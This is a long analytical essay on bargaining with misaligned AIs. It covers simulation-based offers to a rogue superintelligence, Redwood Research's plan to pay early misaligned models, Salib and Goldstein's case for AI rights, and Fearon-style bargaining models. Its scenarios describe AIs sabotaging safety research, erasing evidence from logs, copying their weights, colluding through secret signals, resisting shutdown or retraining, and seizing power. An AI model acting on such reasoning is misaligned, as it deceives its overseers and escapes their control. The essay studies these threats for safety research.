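An AI that informed on the others would also have to convince people that it was telling the truth. Finnveden expected that beyond some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson thought the evidence might sometimes be simple, for example if an AI had tried to copy its own weights out of the company. A careful AI might avoid any plan that another AI could easily expose, but this would at least leave it with fewer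 plans.

The AI Futures Project's story includes a dispute of this kind. The American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned, but by then it has given the Chinese a copy of itself.

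Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence without enhancing their own minds. They couldn't enforce the deal or check whether it was genuine, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Asking the AI for tools to check the deal wouldn't help, because it would sabotage the tools. Even a mathematical proof could exploit a bug in the proof-checking software or mislead people about what had been proved.

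A deal needs trust in both directions unless the two sides exchange everything at once. Ruthenis's objection concerns whether people can trust the AI, and Davidson's point about courts concerns whether the AI can trust people. Ruthenis may be too absolute, since people could check some terms themselves, such as whether the electricity is back on. But to check that no hidden copies remained, or that the AI wouldn't attack in ten years, they would need another AI that was loyal to them.

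Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that people might not. Kokotajlo had invited him to write a five-page scenario in which people win by making such deals. Finnveden said such a story might make the idea seem more likely to him.

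## The case for bargaining through an AI that does not yet exist

A few writers think a rogue AI that has already won might still have a selfish reason to spare people, even if nobody has built a loyal AI to bargain with it. It can't be certain that its victory is real, because it might be in a simulation that an aligned superintelligence runs to see how it treats people. If that superintelligence rewards AIs that spare humanity, a cautious rogue AI might spare humanity just in case. No experiment can settle whether this would work. It depends on how a superintelligence would reason about its own situation, and on what people or aliens elsewhere would offer in exchange.

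### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson posted the idea to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. He asked readers to imagine that either a friendly AI or a rogue one will appear in 2040, and that nothing they do can change which one it is. The rogue AI wants only to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places, but it is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do so.

Nelson suggested publicly promising in advance that, if the friendly AI appears, people will later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have appeared instead, with the same goals and the same observations. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it has calculated C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, they will let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read the internet, so it would know about the promise, and it couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy. The example favours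 Nelson's proposal, because an AI with a finite calculation to finish gives up very little by leaving the Earth alone.

Nelson's blog, which includes *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), also has an "Open Promise" from 2007. People would promise to ask a friendly AI, once they had one, which promise would have helped most, and then to keep that promise. Nelson didn't think they had to work out the best promise themselves. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.00001 of their resources.

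In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson wrote that people would have to be pretty lucky for the strategy to work. An AI might, for example, destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. But he thought the strategy might be worth attempting given the stakes. He also noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar case in 2004 with a human villain, Dr Evil. Elga concluded that the possibility that he is a copy should deter a rational Dr Evil, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

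### Matolcsi's offer

The most developed version of this argument is David Matolcsi's LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi imagines that humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, settles a large part of the universe, and then spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

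To pass, the AI has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes much smarter and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on. Matolcsi doesn't want to punish the AI, partly for moral reasons and partly because it might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

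An AI that has really won faces the same choice, because it doesn't know that its victory isn't simulated. It makes the change to its code, leaves Earth to the humans, and conquers the rest of the universe. By the time it has seen enough of the universe to be sure that nobody is simulating it, the change prevents it from wanting to harm humans.

Matolcsi says this is basically what people mean by acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each help the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. The AI needs some evidence that people would keep their side of the deal, and Matolcsi wrote the post mainly to provide it. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) had already written directly to future AIs, especially unfriendly ones, arguing that exterminating humanity is not in their interest.

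### How large the reward must be

Let q be the probability, in the rogue AI's view, that it is in a test. Let r be the reward for passing, and s the cost of sparing humanity if the victory is real, both as fractions of all the resources that a civilisation could reach. If the AI values each unit of resources equally, it should spare humanity when

q × r > (1 − q) × s.

Matolcsi offers the AI ten planets in exchange for one, so the AI should accept if q is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A larger reward can make up for a smaller probability. If q is 1% and r is one thousandth of all resources, s can be as high as 0.01 × 0.001 / 0.99, or about one part in 100,000.

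One planet is far less than that, but sparing it would also delay the AI if its fastest route into space were to turn the Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. Even at that rate, the reward in the example would make up for a delay of about 1,000 years, and he would be surprised if sparing humanity took more than one year. A commenter replied that the AI would also risk its victory, since people might use the extra year to build a rival. The approved behaviour lets the AI prevent that, but doing so would take some effort.

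It might seem that the simulators could make q as high as they liked by running more tests. Suppose a fraction p of civilisations build an aligned AI, and each of these runs N tests and divides a budget B equally among them, so that r = B/N. The other civilisations each produce one real rogue AI. For every 1 − p real rogue AIs there are then p × N in tests, and the condition becomes

p × N × (B/N) > (1 − p) × s, or p × B > (1 − p) × s.

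The number of tests, N, cancels out of the AI's expected reward. With a thousand tests instead of one, the AI is much more confident that it is in a test, but the reward for passing is only a thousandth as large. Its expected reward therefore depends on how often civilisations succeed and how much they are willing to give.

Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that calculates expected gains in the standard way. He would still run many tests, because the first AI to take over might not reason that way and might give more weight to a high chance of being in a simulation. More tests also help with an AI like Nelson's, since letting each copy finish its sum takes very few resources.

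### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, whose *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) argues against several such hopes, including the hope that AIs with a sophisticated decision theory would be generous trading partners. Soares replies that an AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when it ends up with more paperclips, so someone has to reward it based on what it really does. People who hold such an AI captive can't arrange this unless they understand its mind well enough to know whether it will keep its word, and he thinks people who understood minds that well could probably build an aligned AI instead.

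He thinks simulations don't solve the problem. He sees no reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans rather than for something else. He also points out that people can't compensate the AI by returning part of what it gives them. Suppose they ask for half the universe and promise to spend 1% of the universe on rewarding simulated copies. The AI would get 51% of the universe by agreeing, but it could keep all of it by refusing.

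That calculation is right, but it doesn't apply to Matolcsi's offer. He asks for one planet instead of half the universe, and the reward comes from civilisations that have solved alignment in the ordinary way. The two men then argued at length in the comments about whether there are enough such civilisations.

### Who would pay

Soares and Matolcsi both take seriously the view that quantum mechanics splits reality into many branches, so humanity might survive in one branch and die in another. Soares argued that a 20% chance of success may only reflect ignorance about whether the problem is too hard for this civilisation. If it is too hard, people fail in nearly all branches rather than succeeding in 20% of them. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, humanity survives in only about one branch in 40 billion trillion. Even if the survivors offered everything they owned, they would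 struggle to get a single star for the others.

Matolcsi answered that those providing the compensation don't have to come from a branch that split off recently and could belong to any civilisation similar enough to have the same idea. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, argued that a tiny quantum event decades ago can change who is born. If the birth of one good researcher cuts the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, surviving branches must be at least that common.

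This is a good answer to Soares's figure, but the offer would still fail if only one civilisation in 10 billion succeeded at alignment. If a year's delay made the AI lose one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise have, the survivors would have to give it 100 times everything they had. If 1% of civilisations succeeded, they would need to give only about one part in a million. The offer can therefore work even if alignment is quite unlikely to succeed, but not if it is as unlikely as Soares considers plausible.

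Soares also thought that survivors would waste most of their resources on rescuing civilisations that had never existed, because they couldn't tell which ones were real. He withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi tried to agree the terms of a bet. The survivors could look for real young civilisations in their own part of the universe and test the rogue AIs that those civilisations were about to launch. Soares then pointed out that the survivors wouldn't need a test, since they could introduce themselves and buy the humans from the AI. He conceded that aliens might do this as part of a mutual arrangement more often than he had allowed. But he thought others might buy people for their own purposes, so he expected the result to be weird rather than nice.

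Even if survivors can keep the promise, they may not want to. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that anyone today could bind their future self, and compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a child who had promised only one hundred-millionth of his money would probably keep his word. Dai wasn't persuaded. He argued that people who want to fill the universe with good lives would have a use for every planet, and would see giving up ten planets to get one as a bad trade.

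However, the offer doesn't need everyone's support. If half of all civilisations succeed and a year's delay loses one part in 100 million of the universe, the reward has to be only slightly larger than that loss. Matolcsi calculates that if today's population shared out the universe equally, the shares of about 80 people would be enough. The rogue AI doesn't need to be certain of receiving the reward either. If it thinks there is an even chance that people will keep the promise, they have to offer twice as much.

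### Whether the AI could tell

Soares thinks an AI would know when it had reached the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run, and the AI could check this by solving problems that need a lot of computation. It could also make clever trades on the stock market and see whether the market responded as if millions of human brains were behind it.

Matolcsi agrees that nobody could fool an AI with today's computers, but his simulators are superintelligent and have the resources of galaxies. They need to fool only a young AI that is just clever enough to take over the world. They could interfere with its senses, and if no simulation was good enough, they could use real planets with fake stars in the sky. The AI also cannot know what physics or computers exist outside any simulation it might be in.

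An AI could try to find out whether it is in a simulation by using more and more computing power until a simulation ought to break down. Under Matolcsi's rules, this counts as failing the test. If the AI is in a test, it loses r by probing, and if it isn't, it learns that it can safely take s. The stakes are the same as before, so an AI that should spare humanity should also not probe.

That reasoning fails if the AI can recognise reality without trying, because q is then close to zero. Soares still believes that even a superintelligence would find it hard to fool another one about what is real. Matolcsi's rules also require the young AI to bind all its future versions, which means solving an alignment problem of its own before it becomes much smarter.

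The rogue AI might also ignore the argument. Nelson observed in 2012 that simulation arguments never change how humans act, and that the reasons for this might apply to other powerful minds. Matolcsi guesses that an AI too practical to consider such arguments would fail to take over the world, but he admits that some politically shrewd people would laugh at these arguments.

### Rival offers

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, suggested that a rogue AI that had conquered the universe could simulate young AIs too. Because the AI would usually win, it could run far more simulations than people could, so its younger self would think it was probably in one of these simulations and not in a human one.

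But simulations with no reward don't change the decision. They lower the probability of a human test and the probability of a real victory by the same factor, so the same side of the inequality remains larger. To cancel the human offer, the rogue AI would have to reward its younger selves for being ruthless. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to outbid humans, because an AI that values all planets equally won't give up several to gain one, while some humans would gladly do so to save the Earth.

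Soares also expected bids from other AIs. One that wanted staples might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips in its own universe if the paperclip-maker turned the Earth into staples. Only an AI that cared much less about its last few planets than its first would do this, but such AIs may exist. Michael Vassar had already raised a more general difficulty in a comment on *Things that could go wrong*. The rogue AI might think of another kind of simulation that was more likely, or one that offered a tiny chance of an infinite reward. Matolcsi can't rule this out, but he thinks humanity's descendants are the obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history. That seems reasonable to a human, but the offer only works if the AI, whose mind is alien, thinks so too.

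A related proposal is to reward an AI after the fact instead of simulating it. Redwood Research warned in February 2026 that if developers promised an AI rewards from a future superintelligence, the AI might try to instill its own goals in that superintelligence. The rogue AI could not influence Matolcsi's simulators this way because they are out of its reach.

### What people would get

The offer wouldn't protect people during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but an AI in a hurry would care more about beating its rivals to the rest of the universe. It would probably destroy a country if that made victory more likely. He would still give two planets to an AI that left some people alive and free, or that killed everyone but kept their minds running on computers.

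He would ask more of an AI that cared only about its own survival. In a test, it would be certain to survive if it handed the world to an aligned successor, but would have a 50% chance if it merely spared people and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. If the AI thought there was a 10% chance it was in a test, handing over power instead of just sparing people would add 0.1 × 50 = 5 percentage points to its chance of survival. It should therefore accept a risk of up to about 5.6% that the successor would destroy it in the real world.

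With most other AIs, humanity would keep the Earth and lose the rest of the universe. Matolcsi wants this deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, though he agrees that losing the rest would be a huge tragedy. One critic in the comments thought he made a takeover sound much less bad than it would be, since humanity would lose control of its future even if billions survived. The same critic called such trades a multiplier on success, because they rely on some civilisations solving alignment and then rescuing some that don't.

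## The case for making deals earlier, with weaker AIs

A rogue AI that expects to win doesn't need much from people. A weaker AI that expects its developer to replace it soon is in a much worse bargaining position, so it might accept a modest offer. Some researchers therefore want people to start bargaining before any AI is superintelligent, and to bargain directly rather than through another AI.

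Redwood Research explains the idea with a story set in 2028. An AI company has a model, CoCo-Q, that does nearly all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q is misaligned and would love to dominate the future, but it knows that it couldn't overpower the company, let alone humanity. It usually does as it is told, but it occasionally sabotages safety research, mainly because better research might expose it or change its goals. The sabotage is hard to spot, and nobody finds out. Since there has been no major incident, company leaders and governments ignore calls to slow down. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all of the company's AI research. An AI takeover eventually follows, but CoCo-Q may well gain nothing from it, because CoCo-R has no particular reason to share CoCo-Q's goals.

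Redwood thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this. It counts an AI as "early" if the AI has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor it has shaped. Redwood guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research, so people would have to make their offer before then.

The company would ask the AI to demonstrate its misalignment and stop sabotaging its work. It would also want to know about security holes and any secret signals that copies of the AI would use to collude when monitoring each other. A demonstration might be especially valuable if it persuaded people who had ignored the warnings.

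An AI can't sign an enforceable contract, so the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company. Most of the money would stay invested until the world was stable and people had much better tools for reading an AI's motives. Investigators would use those tools and stored records to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If it had, it could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time to work out what it values. An AI that wanted its reward soon wouldn't like this arrangement. Redwood also recommends paying right away when an AI can immediately show that its behaviour has improved, partly to build a record of kept promises.

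### Hiring a misaligned AI

Such a deal would also give people a defending AI that they didn't have to align. The hired AI would be paid only if humans stayed in control, so it would have a reason to keep them there even though it wasn't loyal to them. It could inspect later models' work and warn people about escape methods it had considered itself.

The AI might prefer to help its successors take over, but Redwood argues that this would usually be a poor bet. A successor might share its goals, but a company could make that less likely by changing the training data between models. The AI could try to give its successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers had already failed at a similar task while working openly. It could also help the successor and hope for a reward, but it couldn't agree terms with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Redwood compares this to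 betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will pay, which has had mixed results for traitors.

Once an emergency began, people would lose much of this advantage, because the rogue AI could then make the hired AI a competing offer. The money in the foundation would be a good reason to refuse only if the hired AI thought people would probably win. The hired AI would therefore be least dependable when people were losing, and it would also be much weaker than its opponent. An early AI seems better suited to preventing a rogue superintelligence than to negotiating with one.

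### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go beyond individual payments and propose that AIs roughly as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them.

The argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer may delete or retrain it at will, and has a strong reason to do so if a replacement would serve the company better. A misaligned AI has an equally strong reason to resist. Because the police and perhaps the army would side with the developer, the AI would have to treat people in general as opponents.

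In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down or changing its goals, and the AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing theirs. The numbers represent how much of what it wants each side gets.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

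If the AI ignores people, they get 3,000 by ignoring it too and 5,000 by attacking. If the AI attacks, they get nothing by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is a dominant strategy for people, meaning that they do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

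The result depends on the assumptions behind Salib and Goldstein's numbers: war destroys a great deal, but a side that attacks still does better than one that only defends itself. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

In this model, the threat of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expects its developer to shut it down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

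Even a right not to be deleted might fail. People would still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it somewhat better. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer this to attacking, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. With 5,000 to divide, the law could give the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, there would be too little to satisfy both, even though the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI would also doubt that people would respect the right for long, since its gains would come at their expense.

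### How small trades change the result

In an ordinary trade, both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the relationship, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

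This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, the two sides would generally just need more trades, but that is true only if both are patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The same limit applies if d is the chance that trade ends after any given round, for example because the AI no longer needs people. The numbers are only illustrative, but an AI that was improving quickly might well expect trade to end soon.

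Even very patient parties might fight, because if either expects the other to attack, its best response is to attack too. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might have it even if AIs were better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for whatever it cared about most. But if it were short of energy, which people need to live, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

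### If the AI is strong enough to win

Salib and Goldstein make their proposal for AIs of "moderate power", which could threaten humanity but would risk a lot by fighting. An AI that could reliably win with few losses, and that had no use for human work, would have no reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that if people waited to consider AI rights until they faced an AI like that, humanity would die whether or not they granted those rights.

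They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, because people who were losing could still destroy what it wanted. They suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it might harm people much less than it harmed the AI. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier.

AI rights could also make matters worse. An AI might spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more intelligent, until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to do this without human oversight, and would fine them or bar them from some kinds of business if they disobeyed. They also oppose giving AIs comprehensive privacy or an unrestricted right to copy themselves. A rogue AI that had spread across the world's computers would already be acting in private and copying itself without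 permission. Legal rights might have given it a reason not to escape, but they would matter little to it afterwards unless it still needed people.

### What could prevent a deal

In June 2026, Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* described a field of a few dozen people who all know each other. The supporters it names include Salib, the philosopher Will MacAskill, and Alexa Pan and Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research. The reporter worries that in such a small group, fringe ideas can become central without enough scrutiny. She quotes no outright opponent, but the supporters raise serious doubts. Salib, for example, points out that an AI that confesses gives its developer a reason to modify it or not deploy it, so even an honest deal might be bad for the AI.

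The AI also has good reason to doubt that an offer is real. Its developer can train false beliefs into it, invent the documents it reads and erase its memory of the talks. Developers often test AIs in fictitious situations without telling them, and Pan told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. An AI that did AI research might know which kinds of evidence were too hard to fake. Finnveden and two collaborators have proposed that companies attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers, and compensate AIs that they deceive in safety tests. But if companies stopped lying to AIs altogether, they would lose many of their methods for training and testing them.

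Even an AI that received its money couldn't be sure of keeping it, because AIs have no property rights. That risk would be smaller if people paid the AI in something it could use immediately.

When an AI and a company each doubt that the other will keep its promise, there may be no price both would accept. Suppose the AI would accept $60 million if it were certain of being paid, and the company would pay up to $100 million for help it was certain to get. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other will keep its promise, the AI would need an offer of $120 million, but the company would offer at most $50 million.

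An AI's preferences may also be unstable. One copy might accept a deal while other copies, working from different instructions, behave as if there were no deal. Further training might change what they all want. Such instability doesn't matter much if the deal is for a single piece of evidence that people can check immediately. But a promise not to seize power would have to hold for nearly every copy over a long period, and people would struggle to tell whether the AI was keeping it.

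Transformer reports one experiment with a real payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. They wanted to know whether it would then stop lying to experimenters. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. However, the money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but not that payment adds anything.

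Payment could encourage misbehaviour. If a company offered $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, an AI might decide to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

The period in which a deal is worth making might also be short. If AI improved very quickly, a company could go within months from having a model it controlled without paying to having one that wanted more than the company could offer.

### Who can bind humanity

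An AI company can promise its own money and computing power, and storage of an AI's weights instead of deletion, but not a share of the distant future, which it doesn't own. A government that took the danger seriously might also object strongly to a private company negotiating with an AI known to be misaligned. An outside research group could promise even less, because it couldn't stop the developer from shutting the AI down.

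An AI's chance of taking over makes little difference to a deal if the AI would settle for a few data centres. But if an AI values every unit of resources equally and has a 1% chance of taking over everything, it should refuse any offer worth less than 1% of everything. It should demand even more if it doubts that people will keep their promise. No company could credibly promise that much.

Governments could promise more. They could pass laws that let AIs own property, and their courts could enforce them, though a later government could repeal the laws. But no government represents humanity as a whole, and none owns the stars and galaxies that the AIs in *AI 2027* divide between them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim any part of space as their territory. States could negotiate a new treaty that set some of space aside for an AI. But most of the people who would lose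 out aren't born yet, and the AI might reasonably wonder whether they would honour an agreement they had no part in.

### What an AI negotiator would change

An AI that negotiated for people could address some of these obstacles. It could question many copies of the other AI to find out whether they would all keep the same bargain, and it might be able to check work too difficult for people to judge. It might also hear the other AI's confession in private and tell people only whether acceptable terms existed. That would make it safer for a misaligned AI to start talking, but only if it believed the company wasn't listening, which might be hard to believe when the company was running both AIs.

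A negotiator couldn't give a company the authority to promise what it doesn't own, or stop a later government from taking back what an earlier one had granted.

A rogue AI that had escaped would be harder to deceive than one still inside a company, whoever negotiated with it. It could keep its own memories and check for itself whether a parliament had passed a law. But it would have a better alternative to a deal than an AI that couldn't escape, so it would probably demand more, and a company's own money would be less likely to satisfy it.

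## Whether a deal exists that both sides prefer to fighting

A war destroys things that one side or the other wants, so both sides might do better by dividing those things in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this. He used a simple model to show that a settlement both sides prefer to war nearly always exists, and then looked for reasons they might fail to reach it. The same model shows roughly what people could hope to get from a rogue superintelligence.

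### The bargaining range

Let everything the two sides are fighting over be worth 1. The rogue AI would win a fight with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the rogue AI c and humanity d, in the same units. On average, the rogue AI gets p − c by fighting, so it should refuse any smaller share. Humanity gets 1 − p − d by fighting, so it should refuse to let the rogue AI have more than p + d. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a fight if the rogue AI's share is between

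p − c and p + d.

The range is c + d wide, which is the combined cost of fighting. In the lawsuit, it was the combined legal fees.

Suppose p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and d = 0.2. The rogue AI expects 0.5 from a fight and humanity expects 0.2, so both prefer any deal that gives the rogue AI between 0.5 and 0.8. If a defending AI then cuts p to 0.3, the range shifts to between 0.2 and 0.5. The range is no wider, so a deal is no easier to find, but people now keep at least half of everything under any deal within it.

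If the rogue AI is almost certain to win and fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.1% of what is at stake, it should refuse any deal that gives it less than about 99.9%. People can then get at most about 0.1%, however terrible the war would be for them.

| | p | c | d | Rogue AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI has the edge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50–80% | 20–50% |
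| Defending AI joins | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20–50% | 50–80% |
| Rogue AI almost sure to win | about 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 99.9–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Only people bear the costs | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 60–80% | 20–40% |

The point in the range where the two sides settle depends on how they bargain. If the rogue AI can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it should demand the top of the range, which leaves people with no more than they expected from fighting. If the two sides split the gains equally, the rogue AI gets p + (d − c)/2, which is 0.65 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

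Under this formula, a destructive weapon like those Vermeer examined improves people's terms only if it would hurt the rogue AI more than it would hurt people, or if it makes people more likely to win. Suppose the government threatened to use electromagnetic pulses in the first case, and this raised the cost of fighting by 0.1 for the rogue AI and by 0.2 for people. An equal split would then leave people with 30% instead of 35%.

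### How much is 0.1%?

Whether people could live on 0.1% depends on what the sides are dividing. If they are dividing only the Earth, 0.1% of the land is about 149,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Bangladesh. Bangladesh is one of the world's most crowded countries, yet only about 2% of humanity lives there.

If the two sides are dividing the reachable universe, even a tiny fraction is enormous. Toby Ord estimates that a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach. A rogue AI that was certain to win a war, but would lose a year by fighting it, should be willing to give up to three galaxies for peace. But people would mostly want the Earth, and an AI in a hurry might need the Earth more than any three galaxies. If leaving the Earth alone delayed it by two years and a war delayed it by one, it would lose less by fighting.

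In Fearon's model, c and d measure each side's cost of war relative to what it could gain. An AI that wants the whole universe would hardly notice the loss of a few chip factories, so its c is tiny. The same loss might be a disaster for an AI that only wants to keep one data centre running. The AI with the smaller ambitions therefore has more reason to avoid a fight, even if both are equally strong.

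### What changes the result

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that there is a range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Both sides recognise that there is one true probability of winning, neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize finely. He thinks all three are mild assumptions for states. They are less safe to make about an AI, whose goals might be very strange.

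Diminishing returns make a deal easier. Suppose the rogue AI values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much to it as the whole. If its chance of winning is p = 0.6 and fighting causes no losses to either side, war is worth 0.6 × √1 = 0.6 to it. A guaranteed share of 0.36 is worth the same, because √0.36 = 0.6. The AI should therefore accept anything above 36%, while people who value every unit equally would let it have up to 60%, so both sides prefer any share between those two figures to fighting.

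This effect nearly disappears when the AI is very likely to win. At p = 0.99, the same AI would insist on 98%.

An AI could also have a goal that requires everything, such as making sure that nobody anywhere can ever interfere with it. Getting 90% might be worth no more to such an AI than getting nothing, so no division of the prize would satisfy it. In principle, the two sides could draw lots instead. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars between their families. In the first case in the table, both sides would prefer a draw that gave the rogue AI a 65% chance of everything to a fight that gave it a 60% chance and did a lot of damage. But whoever lost the draw would have nothing left to protect and would want to fight anyway.

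The two sides might also want different things, which would make a deal much easier to reach. Suppose the Earth is 90% of what people care about but only 0.05% of what the AI cares about. If people keep the Earth and the AI takes the rest, people get 0.9 by their own standards and the AI gets 0.9995 by its own. Even an AI that was certain to win would prefer this deal if the losses from fighting left it with 0.999. The deals in *AI 2027* depend on such differences, and they would fail with an AI that was in a hurry to use the Earth.

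Finally, fighting might harm only people. A rogue AI that fought with an engineered disease could come through almost unharmed. The last row of the table shows that a range still exists in this case, but only because people would give something up to avoid the war. The rogue AI has no reason of its own to accept less than it expects to win. If it were also certain to win, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

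### Three imaginary deals

Supporters of trading with misaligned AIs have sketched three deals to show how humans would have to offer more to a more powerful AI. They admit the examples are simplified and a little absurd.

In the first example, a chatbot has developed a personality that enjoys swearing at users. At present, its best strategy is to hide this personality until it can get away with showing it. Instead, it could offer to cooperate with every safety measure and report when the personality shows up in the wrong place, in return for being allowed to write some rude blog posts for people who choose to read them. People would give up almost nothing in this deal, but it assumes that the AI has a small, stable wish that they can grant.

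The second AI is slightly superhuman. It thinks it would have a 20% chance of taking over the world if it tried, and a further 10% chance of destroying the world by accident. It offers not to try if people give it 25% of everything and don't delete it. In Fearon's terms, the AI expects 20% of everything from an attempt and people expect 70%, so both sides prefer a deal that gives the AI between 20% and 30%. The proposed 25% is in the middle of that range. If the developers then reveal defences that cut the AI's chance of takeover to 5%, while the risk of an accident stays at 10%, the range becomes 5% to 15%. Better security therefore reduces the share people have to give up, which gives AI companies a selfish reason to invest in it.

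The third AI puts its chance of success at 99.9%. The other 0.1% includes the chance that it destroys the world and the chance that people win. The AI offers people 0.05% of the reachable universe if they let it take over peacefully. If people were certain to win whenever the AI failed, and they valued every galaxy equally, they should refuse, since a 0.1% chance of everything would be worth twice the offer. But most people would surely take a tiny part of the universe over near-certain death. Supporters of such deals agree, but add that losing the other 99.95% would be exceptionally bad.

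All three deals depend on the AI's estimate of its own chances, and the second and third AIs have a reason to exaggerate. An AI that explained how it planned to take over would also show people how to stop it. The next AI could also ask for the same terms. If five AIs in a row each took a quarter of what people had left, people would end up with less than 24% of what they started with. The supporters reply that people who kept building misaligned AIs would deserve this.

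### A superintelligence that stops short of taking everything

People might also avoid the worst outcome without a deal if the AI had its own reasons for leaving them something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines a misaligned superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson asks what would stop the AI from taking everything. He considers four cases, giving people a weaker position in each.

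In the first case, governments are strong enough to punish theft. The AI buys zinc instead of stealing it if punishment would be worse for it than paying, and if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by ignoring it. Thompson applies this to moderately powerful AIs, because a superintelligence could evade any punishment.

In the second case, nobody can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If the AI steals everything, people will move their mining elsewhere, so it takes a smaller amount every year instead. In the third case, people have nowhere to go, but the AI still has a reason to hold back, because people who lose everything won't produce much next year. A dictator who wants the economy to do well so that there is more to tax has the same incentive.

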